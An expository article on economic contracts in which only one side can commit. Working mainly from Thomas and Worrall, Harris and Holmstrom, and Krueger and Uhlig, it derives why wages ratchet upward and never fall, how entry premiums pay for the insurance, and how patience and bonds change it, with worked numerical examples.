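# Contracts in which only one side can commit: wages that never fall, delayed rewards, and subagents

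## What does it mean for only one side to be able to commit?

In the economic theory of contracts, one-sided commitment means that one party must keep an agreement in every future circumstance, while the other may leave whenever leaving is better for it. The standard example is employment. The firm is the committed party because it must honour the schedule of wages it promises. The worker is the uncommitted party and can resign at any time for another job. Economists began to work out the consequences around 1980, largely to explain why wages vary less than the value of what workers produce.

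A long-term wage contract is partly insurance, because the worker gives up some pay in good times and the firm props up her pay in bad times. If she can leave in good times, she can avoid giving up that pay. The central question of the theory is how much insurance the contract can still provide.

### The firm and the worker

*Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (Thomas and Worrall, 2007) sets out the usual model. At the start of each period, here a year, both parties see the state of the world, which determines the worker's output and what she could get elsewhere. Either may then quit. If neither does, she produces, and the firm pays the wage the contract sets for the history of good and bad years so far.

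The firm is risk-neutral, so it cares only about average profit. The worker is risk-averse. She prefers a steady wage to a fluctuating one with the same average, because an extra unit of income is worth less to her the more she has. She can neither borrow nor save, an assumption Thomas and Worrall call crucial. She therefore consumes each year what she earns that year, and only the firm can smooth her consumption.

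Hart and Holmstrom (1986), in *The Theory of Contracts*, argue that a firm minds risk less than its workers do because its owners can spread their money over many firms through the stock market, whereas a worker cannot spread her working life over many jobs. They find this explanation less convincing for a recession that hits all firms together. They also ask why a worker doesn't insure her pay with an insurance company instead. One reason is that an insurer cannot see how hard she works, so she could slack and blame her low pay on bad luck.

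In an invented example, the worker produces 100 in a good year and 60 in a bad one, at this firm or any other. Good and bad years are equally likely, regardless of what came before. Her utility from a wage $w$ is $\sqrt{w}$. Both she and the firm value a payoff next year at 0.9 times the same payoff this year.

Her *continuation value* is the discounted value to her of everything the agreement still promises:

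$$V_t = u(w_t) + 0.9\,E[V_{t+1}].$$

For a wage of 78 for life this comes to $\sqrt{78}/(1-0.9)$, or about 88.3.

Her *outside option* is the lifetime value she would get if she left now. If she would then earn what she produces each year, her outside option is about 89.9 at the start of a good year and 87.6 at the start of a bad one.

The *participation constraint* requires that staying be worth at least as much as the outside option. It binds when the two are equal. If she gets 78 for life, the constraint holds in a bad year, when staying is worth 88.3 and the outside option 87.6. It fails in a good year, so she would leave in the first good year.

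A party's *weight* is the number that multiplies its utility in the sum that an efficient agreement maximises. If the firm's weight is 1 and the worker's is $\lambda$, one more unit of wage costs the firm 1 and adds $\lambda u'(w)$ to the worker's part of the sum, so the efficient wage satisfies $\lambda = 1/u'(w)$. In the example, $1/u'(w)$ is $2\sqrt{w}$, so a wage of 64 corresponds to a weight of 16 and a wage of 81 to a weight of 18. A higher weight corresponds to a stronger bargaining position.

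A party's *share* is the fraction of the divided resource that it receives. A worker who earns 82 when she produces 100 has a share of 82 per cent. If she still earns 82 in a year when she produces 60, her share is 137 per cent, and the firm pays the difference from its other funds. A contract that insures her keeps her weight the same in both years, which requires her share to change.

### Three cases

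Suppose the worker starts in a bad year, and firms compete for her until none expects a profit. Her expected output is worth 60 this year and a discounted 720 over all later years, for a total of 780. A constant wage for life has a discounted cost to the firm of ten times the yearly wage.

If both sides can commit, the firm pays 78 every year. A varying wage would cost the firm more than a steady one that left her just as well off. The level depends only on conditions on the day she joined. If she had started in a good year, her expected output would have been worth 820 and the wage would have been 82.

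If neither side can commit and no long-term contract exists, the wage equals current output, 60 in bad years and 100 in good ones. Economists call this a spot market. Thomas and Worrall explain that the worker could leave for another firm whenever a fixed wage fell below her output, and the firm could fire her whenever it rose above her output.

Suppose now that only firms can commit. The promise of 78 for life breaks down in the first good year, and the earlier arithmetic understated the problem because rival firms can commit too. A rival that hires her at the start of a good year expects output worth 820 and can offer her 82 for life without loss. Her own firm must match that offer or lose her, and once it does, it has to keep paying her 82 through every later bad year. This is the ratchet rule, under which pay rises when an outside offer forces it up and never falls. Until that first good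 year she earns 60, which is what she produces, so the firm breaks even before the raise and, in expectation, after it. The 18 that the firm keeps from her output in the good year covers its losses in later bad years. When a new worker accepts such a deduction, it is called an entry premium.

| Who can commit | Wage of a worker who starts in a bad year | Steady lifetime wage she would find equally good |
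|---|---|---|
| Firm and worker | 78 always | 78.0 |
| Firm only | 60 until the first good year, 82 ever after | 77.7 |
| Neither | 60 in bad years, 100 in good years | 76.7 |

The firms break even in all three rows, so the last column measures what commitment is worth to the worker. Here, when only the firm can commit, the worker gets about four fifths of the gain from full commitment. That fraction depends on the numbers chosen, but the ordering is general, because a worker who can bind herself can promise at least as much as one who can't.

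In a bad year that follows a good one, the firm owes the worker wages worth 820 and expects output worth 780, so it would gain by dismissing her. Its promise therefore has to cover dismissal as well as pay, because a promise not to cut her wage would commit it to very little if it could fire her at will. *Contractual Models of the Labor Market* (Holmstrom, 1981) requires that the firm not lay the worker off or replace her when the market wage drops below the contract wage.

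### Why the firm and not the worker?

Only the firm can commit, partly because courts can order it to pay wages it owes but do not force people to stay in a job. Holmstrom attributes the rise of contract wages in a strong labour market to "legal constraints on involuntary servitude".

Hart and Holmstrom have doubts about this argument. They point out that the servitude would be voluntary, because the worker would have agreed to it at the start. A contract could also let her leave but charge her an exit fee. They noted in 1986 that firms were using such fees more often (to recover the cost of training, for instance) and that courts seemed prepared to enforce them. Ordinary contract law would go further and make a worker who quits compensate the firm for what it loses. In their two-date model, she would pay the difference between her output and her wage. She would then never gain by quitting,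 so the contract would again give her a constant wage that fully insures her.

So the worker's freedom to leave is a contestable assumption about enforcement. Hart and Holmstrom offer two defences of it. First, a worker may disappear, and then nobody collects the exit fee. Second, people also quit because they fall ill or because the job has become unbearable. If the firm cannot verify the reason, a large fee would hit them when they can least afford it, so a risk-averse worker would refuse to sign. The second defence seems stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone evading a debt, but Hart and Holmstrom add that it complicates the model and that they do not know how well the usual results would hold.

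The other part of the answer is reputation. A firm hires repeatedly, and future workers can see how it treated past ones. In a small model in Holmstrom's 1981 paper, workers don't know how badly recessions hurt a given firm, so they judge their risk of being laid off by how many people it dismissed in the last recession, and they demand higher wages from a firm with a bad record. A firm that cared only about the present would lay off workers until the output of the last one retained covered her wage. A firm that cares about the future keeps more workers. The less it discounts the future, the closer it comes to the number it would have promised to keep in a binding contract, though it reaches that number only if it doesn't discount the future at all.

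That is a reason to treat full commitment by the firm as a limiting case. Holmstrom also suspected that reputation could support only simple promises about events that recur regularly, not wages that vary with circumstances, though he thought the modelling of the time was too primitive to settle the matter. A promise never to cut pay meets that standard fairly well, because a worker can check it against her last payslip. To check a promise to pay according to the firm's true profitability, she would need to know how profitable the firm was.

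### Where the theory came from

The study of one-sided commitment grew out of implicit contract theory, which Costas Azariadis, Martin Baily and Donald Gordon founded in the mid-1970s. They proposed that firms insure workers through long-term understandings, many of them unwritten, and that this is why wages can differ from the value of current output even in equilibrium. In the basic version, both sides keep to the agreement.

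The obvious objection was that workers quit. Hart and Holmstrom show that this can eliminate insurance when work takes place at only one date and the worker is equally productive everywhere. The firm must pay at least her output to keep her and cannot afford to pay more, so she gets the spot wage. Holmstrom's *Equilibrium Long-Term Labor Contracts*, a 1980 working paper published in 1983, avoids this result by adding an earlier date of work. The worker accepts less than her output at first, and the firm uses the difference to guarantee a minimum wage later.

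Harris and Holmstrom (1982), in *A Theory of Wage Dynamics*, reached a similar result from a different kind of risk. In their model, nobody knows at first how able a worker is, and she and the firms learn this together by watching what she produces. Her wage never declines with age, and it rises only when her market value climbs above what she already earns. The firm insures her against turning out to be less able than everyone hoped.

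In the model of Thomas and Worrall's *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (1988), firm and worker "can both costlessly renege", although the paper is often cited for one-sided commitment. A long-term contract survives because everyone sees a breach and nobody signs a contract with the offending party again, so that party has to trade at the spot wage from then on. This threat restrains both the firm and the worker, up to a point. The wage stays where it is unless it falls outside an interval around the current spot wage. It then moves by the smallest amount that brings it back inside, so it can go down as well as up. Removing the firm's option to renege, as Thomas and Worrall do in their 2007 survey, gives the one-sided model. The intervals then have no upper end, so nothing can push the wage down.

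### Parts of one agent

The parties to such a contract could also be subagents, which are parts of an agent modelled as having their own preferences. For example, someone's wish to finish a degree may compete with a wish to spend the evening with friends. If such parts divide control over what the agent does, we can treat them as parties to an agreement, each with a weight and a share. Most of them could presumably stop cooperating when it suited them. But one might be fixed in place, such as an overseer value that training has instilled and the other parts cannot alter, and it could play the role of the firm. The economists above did not ask what happens when one part of an agent can bind itself and the others cannot, so any answer drawn from their work is a derivation and needs its own defence. Much will depend on whether a subagent has anything that counts as an outside option. The worker's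 raise to 82 came from a rival employer's offer, and it is not obvious who would make such an offer to a subagent.

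## Why does pay rise with outside offers and never fall?

The worker in the example earned 60 until the first good year and 82 from then on. The firm could have kept her in other ways, such as paying her more in good years and less in bad ones. To show that the ratchet is the best method, Thomas and Worrall take a contract that breaks the ratchet rule and change two of its wages slightly. The change saves the firm money and leaves the worker just as well off, so the original contract was not the best.

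The best contract here gives the firm the most profit while keeping the firm's initial promise to the worker and meeting her participation constraint in every later circumstance. The firm has no participation constraint because it is committed.

### A falling wage is wasteful

Suppose the firm pays her 81 this year and will pay her 64 next year if next year is bad, which has a probability of one half. With the utility function $\sqrt{w}$ and a discount factor of 0.9, raising the bad-year wage from 64 to 65 increases her expected utility today by $0.9 \times 0.5 \times (\sqrt{65}-\sqrt{64})$, or about 0.028. In exchange, she would accept a cut in this year's wage from 81 to about 80.50, which lowers her utility by the same amount. The firm saves about 0.50 this year, and the expected discounted cost of the raise is 0.45, so the firm gains about 0.05.

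The gain comes from the worker's aversion to risk, which the firm does not share. In general, let $\beta$ be the discount factor and $\pi$ the probability of the state in which the later wage applies. If the firm raises that wage by a small amount $\Delta$, the cut $x$ in the current wage that leaves her indifferent satisfies

$$u'(w_t)\,x = \beta\pi\,u'(w_{t+1})\,\Delta.$$

The firm's expected profit then changes by

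$$x-\beta\pi\Delta = \beta\pi\Delta\left[\frac{u'(w_{t+1})}{u'(w_t)}-1\right].$$

The bracket is positive whenever the wage falls between the two dates, because marginal utility is higher at the lower wage.

We still have to check that the change never makes the worker leave. Next year, in the state where the firm raised her wage, she is better off, so she has less reason to leave. Nothing changes in the other states. Her continuation value this year is unchanged because the cut and the raise cancel out for her, so her continuation value in every earlier year is unchanged too. The change therefore violates none of her constraints, and a contract with a falling wage cannot be the best one.

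This is half of Thomas and Worrall's Lemma 1. They prove it for a model in which the firm can quit too, so they need an extra condition: the firm must be better off staying next year than quitting, or the higher wage might make it quit. A committed firm always meets that condition because it can't quit.

### A rising wage may be the best available

The firm would also like to smooth out a rising wage. Suppose it pays 64 this year and 81 next year if next year is good. It could lower next year's good wage to 80 and raise this year's wage to about 64.40, and today she would be indifferent between the two contracts. The firm would pay about 0.40 more now and save an expected 0.45 later.

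By next year she has already received and spent the extra 0.40, so she compares a wage of 80 with what she could get elsewhere. If 81 was only just enough to keep her, she leaves. The firm is trying to pay her for a promise to stay for less, but she cannot commit to staying. When the wage falls, the firm is the one that has to commit, and it can bind itself to pay more later.

If 81 was more than enough to keep her, a small cut won't make her leave. The firm can then make the trade, so the original contract was not the best one. So the wage rises only when her participation constraint binds at the later date, which is the other half of Lemma 1. Otherwise it stays the same.

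*Models of Wage Dynamics* (Mukoyama, 2005) gives a short proof of the same pattern, and a two-period example, for Harris and Holmstrom's model of workers whose ability is unknown at first. Using invented numbers in his example, suppose a new worker's expected output is 80. After one period it becomes 100 if her results are good and 60 if they are bad, with equal probability. There is no discounting, and competition leaves the firm with no expected profit.

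A constant wage of 80 fails because she leaves after good results. A wage equal to her expected output (80 at first, then 100 after good results or 60 after bad ones) keeps her, but it falls after bad results, so the firm can do better by moving some pay from the first period to the bad outcome. The best contract pays 73.3 in the first period, then 100 after good results or 73.3 after bad ones. The firm uses what it holds back in the first period to pay her more than she produces if her results are bad.

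### How far the wage rises

The *floor wage* of a state is the first wage in the cheapest contract that starts in that state and gives the worker exactly the value of her outside option. Competition among firms determines the floor wages, but we can take them as given in the derivation.

Each state has only one floor wage. Suppose two different contracts both gave the worker the value of her outside option at the lowest cost to the firm. The firm could instead pay the average of the two wages in every circumstance, at the same expected cost. Because the worker is risk-averse, she would prefer this, so the firm could lower her first wage slightly and still keep her. The new contract would then cost less than the original two, so neither of them could have been the cheapest.

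The floor also doesn't depend on how the parties reached the current state. The chances of future good and bad years depend only on that state, so whenever the constraint binds there, the firm faces the same problem of delivering the outside option as cheaply as possible. If the rest of the existing contract delivered it at a higher cost, the firm could switch to the cheapest contract.

Thomas and Worrall point out that the firm can often keep the worker at a wage below the floor by promising her more later. In the running example, the floor in a good year is 82, and paying 82 for life costs the firm 820. Paying 72 in the good year and about 83.15 in every later year would also keep her, but it would cost about 820.4, because the firm has to compensate her for the less even pay.

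To complete the argument, we need Thomas and Worrall's Lemma 2: in a given state, a worker with a higher continuation value also has a higher current wage. Suppose instead that the firm delivers the extra value entirely through later raises, so that a generous contract pays no more today than a mean one. Then there must be a first later date when the generous contract pays a higher wage and gives more value from then on. Just before that date, its wage was no higher than the mean contract's, and the mean contract's wage has not fallen, so the generous contract's wage must have risen. By Lemma 1, the worker's constraint must bind, and she gets exactly the value of her outside option from then on. The mean contract must give her at least that much, or she would leave, so the generous contract cannot give her more, which contradicts the supposition.

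Now suppose that a new state arrives whose floor is above the old wage. If the worker's constraint were slack, the wage couldn't rise, so it would stay below the floor. But a slack constraint also means that she gets more than her outside option, so by Lemma 2 her wage would be above the floor. This is a contradiction, so the constraint binds and the wage rises to the floor.

If the old wage is above the floor, the constraint cannot bind, because the wage would then drop to the floor and Lemma 1 rules out a drop. So the constraint is slack and the wage stays where it is. If the old wage equals the floor, it doesn't move either. Writing $\underline{w}_s$ for the floor wage in state $s$, the ratchet rule is

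$$w_{t+1}=\max\left(w_t,\ \underline{w}_{s_{t+1}}\right).$$

This is Thomas and Worrall's Proposition 1 for a firm that can commit.

### Five years under the rule

Suppose the floor wages over five years are 10, 8, 12, 9 and 15, and the worker starts at the floor.

| Year | Floor wage | Contract wage | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | She starts at the floor |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | The floor drops and the wage stays |
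| 3 | 12 | 12 | An outside offer forces a raise |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | The floor drops and the wage stays |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | An outside offer forces a raise |

The past affects her wage only through the highest floor so far. If the floor in year 4 had been 3 instead of 9, she would still have earned 12. If the floors of years 2 and 3 had been swapped, she would have got her raise a year earlier, but her pay in years 3, 4 and 5 would have been the same.

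The starting wage can be higher than the floor if the worker has enough bargaining power when she joins. If she starts at 11, she earns 11, 11, 12, 12 and 15, so the higher starting wage makes no difference from year 3 onwards. If she starts at 13, she earns 13 until year 5, when her wage rises to 15. Once the constraint binds, her wage depends only on the current state and not on anything that happened earlier. Koeppl (2014), in *Dynamic Contracts*, calls this "amnesia".

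If there is a highest possible floor, the wage stops changing for good once that floor arrives. Graves and Sargent computed an example in a notebook that accompanies a macroeconomics textbook. A villager receives an uncertain income of between 6 and 10 each period, and only a moneylender who keeps his promises can insure her. She may walk away at any time, but she must then live on her own income forever. An income of 6 is the most common, with a probability of about 61 per cent, and an income of 10 comes up in fewer than 2 per cent of periods. In their simulation, her consumption rises in steps, never falls, and becomes constant the first time she receives 10.

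The example also shows how little may be needed to keep someone. When her income is 10, a constant consumption of about 6.7 makes her indifferent between staying and leaving. She hands over the other 3.3 that period because on her own she would usually have only 6 in later periods. Her outside option is much worse than that of the worker with rival employers, but the same rule applies with a different floor.

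### The same rule in weights

The worker's weight, $1/u'(w)$, rises with her wage, so a wage that never falls corresponds to a weight that never falls. Koeppl derives this directly for an insurer and a household, and the same steps work for a firm and a worker.

Let $\lambda_0$ be the weight that delivers what the firm promised at the start. For each later date, let $\alpha_t$ measure how much the participation constraint costs the firm, that is, how much its profit would rise per unit of utility if she were willing to stay for slightly less. This number is zero when the constraint is slack and is never negative. The constraint at date $t$ concerns her utility at that date and at all later ones, so $\alpha_t$ adds to her weight from then on. The weights accumulate:

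$$\frac{1}{u'(w_t)}=\lambda_t=\lambda_0+\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_t.$$

So her weight stays constant until the participation constraint binds, then rises just enough to keep her. In the running example, her weight is 15.5 while she earns 60 and rises to 18.1 when the first good year raises her wage to 82. With the same utility function, the weights for the five wages in the table are 6.3, 6.3, 6.9, 6.9 and 7.7.

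The firm has committed to carrying the accumulated weight in the formula forward even when nothing outside the contract forces it to. In a bad year after the raise, the worker would have no better offer, and the firm would like to go back to a weight of 15.5 and a wage of 60. Marcet and Marimon (1998), in *Recursive Contracts*, interpret the temptation to break a commitment as the planner's wish to reset the accumulated part of the weights to zero.

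Marcet and Marimon show that the principle goes well beyond wages. Without participation constraints, an efficient agreement maximises a sum with fixed weights. With them, each party's weight depends on how often and how tightly its constraint has bound in the past. One of their examples is a partnership whose members pool their incomes and invest together, and any member can leave for good and live on her own income. All the members are averse to risk, and consumption satisfies

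$$\frac{u'(c_i)}{u'(c_j)}=\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_i}.$$

When one partner's constraint binds, her weight rises relative to everyone else's. If there is no more to divide than before, the others must consume less, even though their own weights have not fallen. The worker's wage never falls because her weight never falls and the firm absorbs every shortfall. The weight is more basic than the wage. For instance, Thomas and Worrall find that when hours of work can vary, the updating rule applies to the worker's marginal utility, the inverse of her weight, and not to her hourly wage.

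### What the proof assumes

Besides the firm's commitment, the derivation relies on several assumptions, and the wage can fall if some of them fail.

- The firm and the worker discount the future equally. Both multiply next year's amounts by $\beta$, so $\beta$ cancels when we compare what the later raise costs the firm with what it is worth to her. A worker much more impatient than the firm might prefer 81 now and 64 later.
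- The firm is neutral to risk and can always pay. It must not mind which years its losses fall in, and it must have the money to pay 82 to someone who produces 60.
- Both sides see the state of the world and know the worker's outside option. Otherwise the firm could not tell when an outside offer required a raise, or how large the raise had to be.
- The worker neither saves nor borrows. Mukoyama notes that only the ban on borrowing is crucial, because she wouldn't want to save under the best contract anyway. Her wage never falls, so she has no worse-paid year to save for. She might well want to borrow against future raises.
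- The worker cannot post a bond, a sum paid in advance that she would forfeit by quitting. A large enough bond would restore full insurance, as an exit fee would. Thomas and Worrall leave this possibility aside because such payments are uncommon in practice and the law may restrict them.

The derivation also assumes that the outside option depends only on the current state, which gives each state a single floor wage and makes the rule simple. The argument against falling wages doesn't depend on this assumption. If a worker's outside option also depended on how long she had been in the job, for example, the floors would vary with her history, but the firm would still lose money by planning to cut her pay.

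## Who pays for a wage that cannot fall?

The derivation of the ratchet rule took the floor wages as given. Competition among firms has to produce them, and it is not obvious that competition allows any insurance. A worker who quits can sign an equally good contract with another firm the same day, and nobody penalizes her for leaving. People usually stay in a burdensome arrangement because they would lose something by leaving, but this worker seems to lose nothing, so she could switch firms whenever her contract paid less than a rival would.

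Thomas and Worrall call this an apparent paradox and resolve it by looking at the start of the contract. A new worker accepts a wage below her output, so she pays for the insurance before she needs it. If she left later, she would have to pay again at the next firm.

### Paying before the result is known

Suppose a career lasts two periods and nobody discounts the future. The worker produces 10 in the first period. In the second, she produces either 14 or 6 with equal probability, at this firm or any other. Competition leaves firms with an expected profit of zero.

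No later period follows the second one, so a rival will then pay her exactly what she produces. If her output is high, her own firm must pay her 14 to keep her. If it is low, rivals offer only 6, and by the ratchet rule her wage stays at its first-period level $w$. The firm breaks even if

$$w+\tfrac12\cdot 14+\tfrac12\,w=20,$$

which gives a wage of about 8.67. The entry premium is the difference between 10 and 8.67, or 1.33. When her output is low, the firm pays 8.67 for work worth 6 and loses 2.67. This happens half the time, so the expected loss is 1.33, the same as the premium.

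The premium is only 1.33, although a guarantee of 10 would cost the firm an expected 2 in the second period. Deducting the premium from her first wage also lowers the wage that the firm guarantees, which reduces the guarantee's expected cost to 1.33.

The table's last column gives the constant wage that she would find equally good if her utility were the logarithm of her wage.

| Who can commit | First period | Second period, high output | Second period, low output | Equally good steady wage |
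|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm and worker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Firm only | 8.67 | 14 | 8.67 | 9.77 |
| Neither | 10 | 14 | 6 | 9.57 |

The one-sided contract gives the worker a little under half of the gain she would get from full commitment. Her utility function affects only the last column. The 8.67 follows from the ratchet rule and zero profit alone, so any risk-averse worker would get it.

Workers rather than the firm pay for the insurance in both of the first two rows, but different workers pay in each. If both sides can commit, workers whose output turns out to be high give up 4 each, and that money supports the workers whose output is low. If workers can leave, the firm cannot collect from those with high output afterward, so it collects a premium of 1.33 from every worker before anyone knows whose output will be high. A worker with high output then produces 24 over her career and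 earns 22.67, because she never gets her premium back. A worker with low output produces 16 and earns 17.33.

### Workers of unknown ability

In the model of Harris and Holmstrom, the risk comes from what the worker and the firms gradually learn about her ability $\eta$, which is fixed. Her output in year $t$ is

$$y_t=\eta+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is luck, which averages zero. One good year may therefore mean that she is able or only that she was lucky. Every firm sees her output, so all firms and the worker herself hold the same beliefs about her.

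Mukoyama gives a version in which ability and luck both follow normal distributions and the variance of luck is 1. At the start of year $t$, everyone expects her to produce $m_t$, and the precision of that belief, which is one divided by its variance, is $h_t$. After seeing her output, they update by Bayes' rule:

$$m_{t+1}=\frac{h_t m_t+y_t}{h_t+1},\qquad h_{t+1}=h_t+1.$$

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest result. If the initial precision is 1, the first year's result gets a weight of one half and the tenth year's a weight of one eleventh. Her estimated ability can go up or down every year, but the changes tend to shrink as evidence accumulates.

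In a spot market she would earn $m_t$ each year. Under the one-sided contract, a firm that hires her in year $t$ pays her $m_t-k_t$, where $k_t$ is the entry premium, and then follows the ratchet rule. We can find the premium from the condition that the firm breaks even on a new contract. What it keeps this year must equal what it expects to lose later:

$$k_t=\beta\,E[L_{t+1}].$$

Here $L_{t+1}$ is the discounted loss that the firm will expect on the rest of the contract a year from now. The loss is zero if an outside offer has forced a raise by then, because the firm breaks even again after a raise. Otherwise, her wage is at or above what a new employer would pay, and the firm bears the difference.

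With normal distributions, the estimate for a worker expected to produce 50 is as likely to drop by 5 as the estimate for one expected to produce 100. The two workers therefore pay the same premium if they are the same age and their estimates are equally precise. Age matters because a younger worker has more years left, so the firm has to honour the guarantee for longer. Precision matters because a less precise estimate can fall further. The premium is therefore highest at the start of a career, and it is zero in the last year.

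The premium is easy to calculate when only one more year of work remains after the present one. Without discounting, the firm's loss next year is the amount, if any, by which the new estimate falls short of her wage, so

$$k_t=E\left[\max(m_t-k_t-m_{t+1},\,0)\right].$$

The premium is about 0.28 times the standard deviation of the coming change in the estimate of the worker's ability. If the luck in a year's output and the uncertainty about her ability both have a standard deviation of 10, the change in the estimate has a standard deviation of about 7.1, and the premium is about 2. If the standard deviation of the uncertainty about her ability is 5 instead, those figures fall to about 2.2 and 0.6.

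Together, the ratchet rule and the premium make average pay rise with age even when average output does not. Suppose a group of workers start in the same year with the same expected ability. Their average ability never changes, so on average they produce as much at 60 as at 25. Their average pay starts below their output and cannot fall. Since firms break even over the career, average pay must later exceed output. In the two-period example, average pay rises from 8.67 to 11.33 while average output stays at 10. An economist who saw only the pay might conclude that experience had made these workers more productive.

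Good results explain only part of the rise in wages. A worker whose results are exactly as expected every year also gets raises, because a rival would charge her a smaller premium as she gets older and her ability becomes better known. By her last year, her wage has reached her expected output.

Pay also becomes more unequal within the group. Everyone starts on the same wage, and some then get raises for good results. Workers with consistently poor results stay at the entry wage, because nobody's pay can drop below it. In the two-period example, the gap between the best and worst paid grows from zero to 5.33, whereas in a spot market it would grow to 8.

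Using Portuguese data, *Are Starting Wages Reduced by an Insurance Premium for Preventing Wage Decline?* (2015) rejects the prediction that real employers deduct such a premium.

### Why competition does not destroy the insurance

Krueger and Uhlig study the general problem in *Competitive Risk Sharing Contracts with One-Sided Commitment* (2003; journal version 2006). Their paper is about insurers and customers with uncertain incomes, but we can read "firm" for insurer, "worker" for customer, "output" for income and "wage" for consumption. The worker sees her output for the year and can then move freely to any other firm, which treats her like any other newcomer even if she has just broken an agreement. Krueger and Uhlig chose this extreme case to find out whether the promises her present firm has already made are enough on their own to keep her.

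They begin with an argument that firms cannot insure workers at all. Because firms compete, a new contract costs a firm the expected value of the worker's output. From next year on, the existing contract must be worth at least as much to her as a new one, or she will leave, so it must cost the firm at least as much as her output from then on. The firm therefore cannot pay her more than her output this year, because it would never recover the difference. Competition also prevents it from paying her less, so her wage equals her output every year.

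The last step is wrong because competition determines the value of the whole contract, and this year's wage is only part of it. A firm can pay a worker less than her output now if it pays more later, and a rival cannot make her a better offer without losing money.

Krueger and Uhlig work out the wages for the case in which output is drawn afresh each year and both sides discount the future equally. Let $y_i$ be the possible levels of output, from lowest to highest, let $\pi_i$ be their probabilities, and let $1/R$ be the firm's discount factor, where $R$ is one plus the interest rate. With some rearrangement, their formula for the wage of a worker who joins when her output is $y_i$ becomes

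$$c_i=y_i-\frac1R\sum_{j<i}\pi_j\,(y_i-y_j).$$

The deduction is the discounted expected drop in output from this year to next, counting a rise as zero. If output stays the same, the firm is in the same position as now, and if output rises, an outside offer resets the contract. In both cases the firm expects to break even from then on. If output drops from $y_i$ to $y_j$, the firm pays the same wage for less output, and it expects to lose exactly $y_i - y_j$ from then on.

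Suppose output is 60, 80 or 100 with equal probability and the discount factor is 0.9. Someone who joins when her output is 100 gives up 18 and earns 82. Someone who joins at 80 gives up 6 and earns 74 until her output first reaches 100, when her wage rises to 82. Someone who joins at 60 gives up nothing, because her output cannot fall further, and she has no insurance yet. Krueger and Uhlig see the same pattern in health and car insurance. A healthy person can buy cover and keep it when she falls ill, but someone who is already ill may not find an insurer who will take her at a reasonable price.

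The worker stays because she has paid up front, and that payment is also why the firm must be able to commit. In the running example, the 18 that the firm keeps in her first good year has to cover an average loss of 2 in every later year. Once it has the 18, the firm would gain by breaking the contract. It also has to hold the 18 as a reserve rather than count it as profit. Krueger and Uhlig prove that no insurance would be possible if firms had to avoid losses on average once their workforce had settled into its long-run pattern.

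### Insurance as a one-way trade

Krueger and Uhlig show that the long-term contract gives the worker the same consumption as a simpler arrangement, in which she can buy contingent claims at fair prices but cannot sell any. Each claim pays one unit next period if a particular event occurs and nothing otherwise. Selling a claim she doesn't own would be a short sale, which amounts to borrowing because she would be promising to pay somebody later.

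In the two-period example, a claim that pays 1 if the worker's output is low costs 0.5. In the first period she buys 2.67 of them for 1.33, which leaves her with 8.67. If her output is low, she gets 6 from her work and 2.67 from the claims, which is again 8.67. She would also like to sell claims that pay if her output is high, so that she could spend part of the 14 she would then produce in advance. Nobody will buy them, because she could leave without paying.

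So the worker never owes the firm anything. After her first payment, her expected future wages are always worth at least as much as her expected future output. Krueger and Uhlig compare this with a result by Bulow and Rogoff (1989) about lending to governments. If a country can default and then deal with other lenders as before, nobody will lend to it, although it can still buy insurance by paying in advance. If leaving has some cost for the worker, she can also sell a few claims, up to the point where she would rather leave than pay.

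The equivalence also shows that the firm can replace a lifelong promise with a series of one-year promises, provided that whoever sells the claims pays out on them.

Krueger and Uhlig also obtain the same contract without rival firms, using a single firm and a single worker who can demand new terms at any time and has all the bargaining power. She pushes the firm until it only breaks even on the rest of the contract, exactly as a rival's offer would. In this sense, she has an outside option as long as she can reopen the agreement.

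### How patience determines the amount of insurance

The worker pays first and receives her protection later, so how much she buys depends on her patience. Let $\beta$ be her discount factor. If $\beta R=1$, she and the firm are equally patient, so the ratchet rule holds and she is fully insured once her output first reaches its highest level. Krueger and Uhlig call this full insurance in the limit, because she may have to wait for it.

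If she is impatient enough, there is no insurance at all. Consider her in the best state, when giving up a small amount hurts least. One unit of pay costs her $u'(y_{\max})$ in utility. The firm can return $R$ units on average next year, and they are worth most to her if her output is then at its lowest. The trade is not worth making if

$$\beta R\,u'(y_{\min})\le u'(y_{\max}).$$

This is the condition that Krueger and Uhlig derive for no insurance. The worker gets partial insurance when $\beta R$ is above $u'(y_{\max})/u'(y_{\min})$ but below 1. Her wage jumps in a good year and then falls in steps through the bad years. These conditions apply when output is drawn afresh each year. If output has only two levels, Krueger and Uhlig can also calculate the number and size of the steps. If the worker is more patient than the firm, she wants her pay to keep rising forever, and the model generally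 has no stable long-run pattern.

The table applies their equations to the running example. The firm's discount factor stays at 0.9, output is 60 or 100, and utility is the square root of the wage.

| Worker's discount factor | Wage in a good year | Wages in the bad years that follow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 82 | 82 for as long as they last |
| 0.85 | 88.9 | 79.3, 70.7, 63.1, then 60 |
| 0.80 | 93.7 | 74.0, then 60 |
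| 0.69 or less | 100 | 60 |

With a discount factor of 0.80, the worker gives up 6.3 in a good year and gets 14 more than she produces if the next year is bad. Her insurance then runs out, and she can renew it only in another good year. At 0.85, she gives up 11.1, and the insurance gradually declines over four bad years.

At 0.80 she gets little insurance, even though she dislikes risk and the firm charges a fair price, because the price is fair by the firm's discount factor, not hers. The firm sets aside 90 now for every 100 it expects to pay next year, while to her, ignoring risk, 100 next year is worth only 80 now. Protection has to be valuable enough to her to make up for that difference, and the last bit of protection is never valuable enough.

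### Why workers don't post bonds

The entry premium cannot keep a worker from leaving if her output turns out to be high. She paid for protection against low output, and in the two-period example that protection is worthless once her output is 14, so she gives up nothing by leaving. A refundable bond is different because she would lose it by leaving, whatever her output.

Suppose that at the start of the second period, before anyone knows her output, the worker posts a bond of 4 with the firm. If she stays, the firm pays her 14 whatever she produces, which leaves her 10 after the bond. If her output is high and she leaves, a rival pays her 14, but she loses the bond and again has 10. She therefore has no reason to leave. The firm can pay her 10 in the first period too, so she gets the same steady 10 as under full commitment. She is willing to post the bond because she doesn't yet know her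 output and prefers a certain 10 to an even chance of 14 or 6.

A smaller bond restores part of the insurance. With a bond of 2, the firm only has to leave her with 12 when her output is high, so it can guarantee her 9.33 in the other cases, up from 8.67 without a bond.

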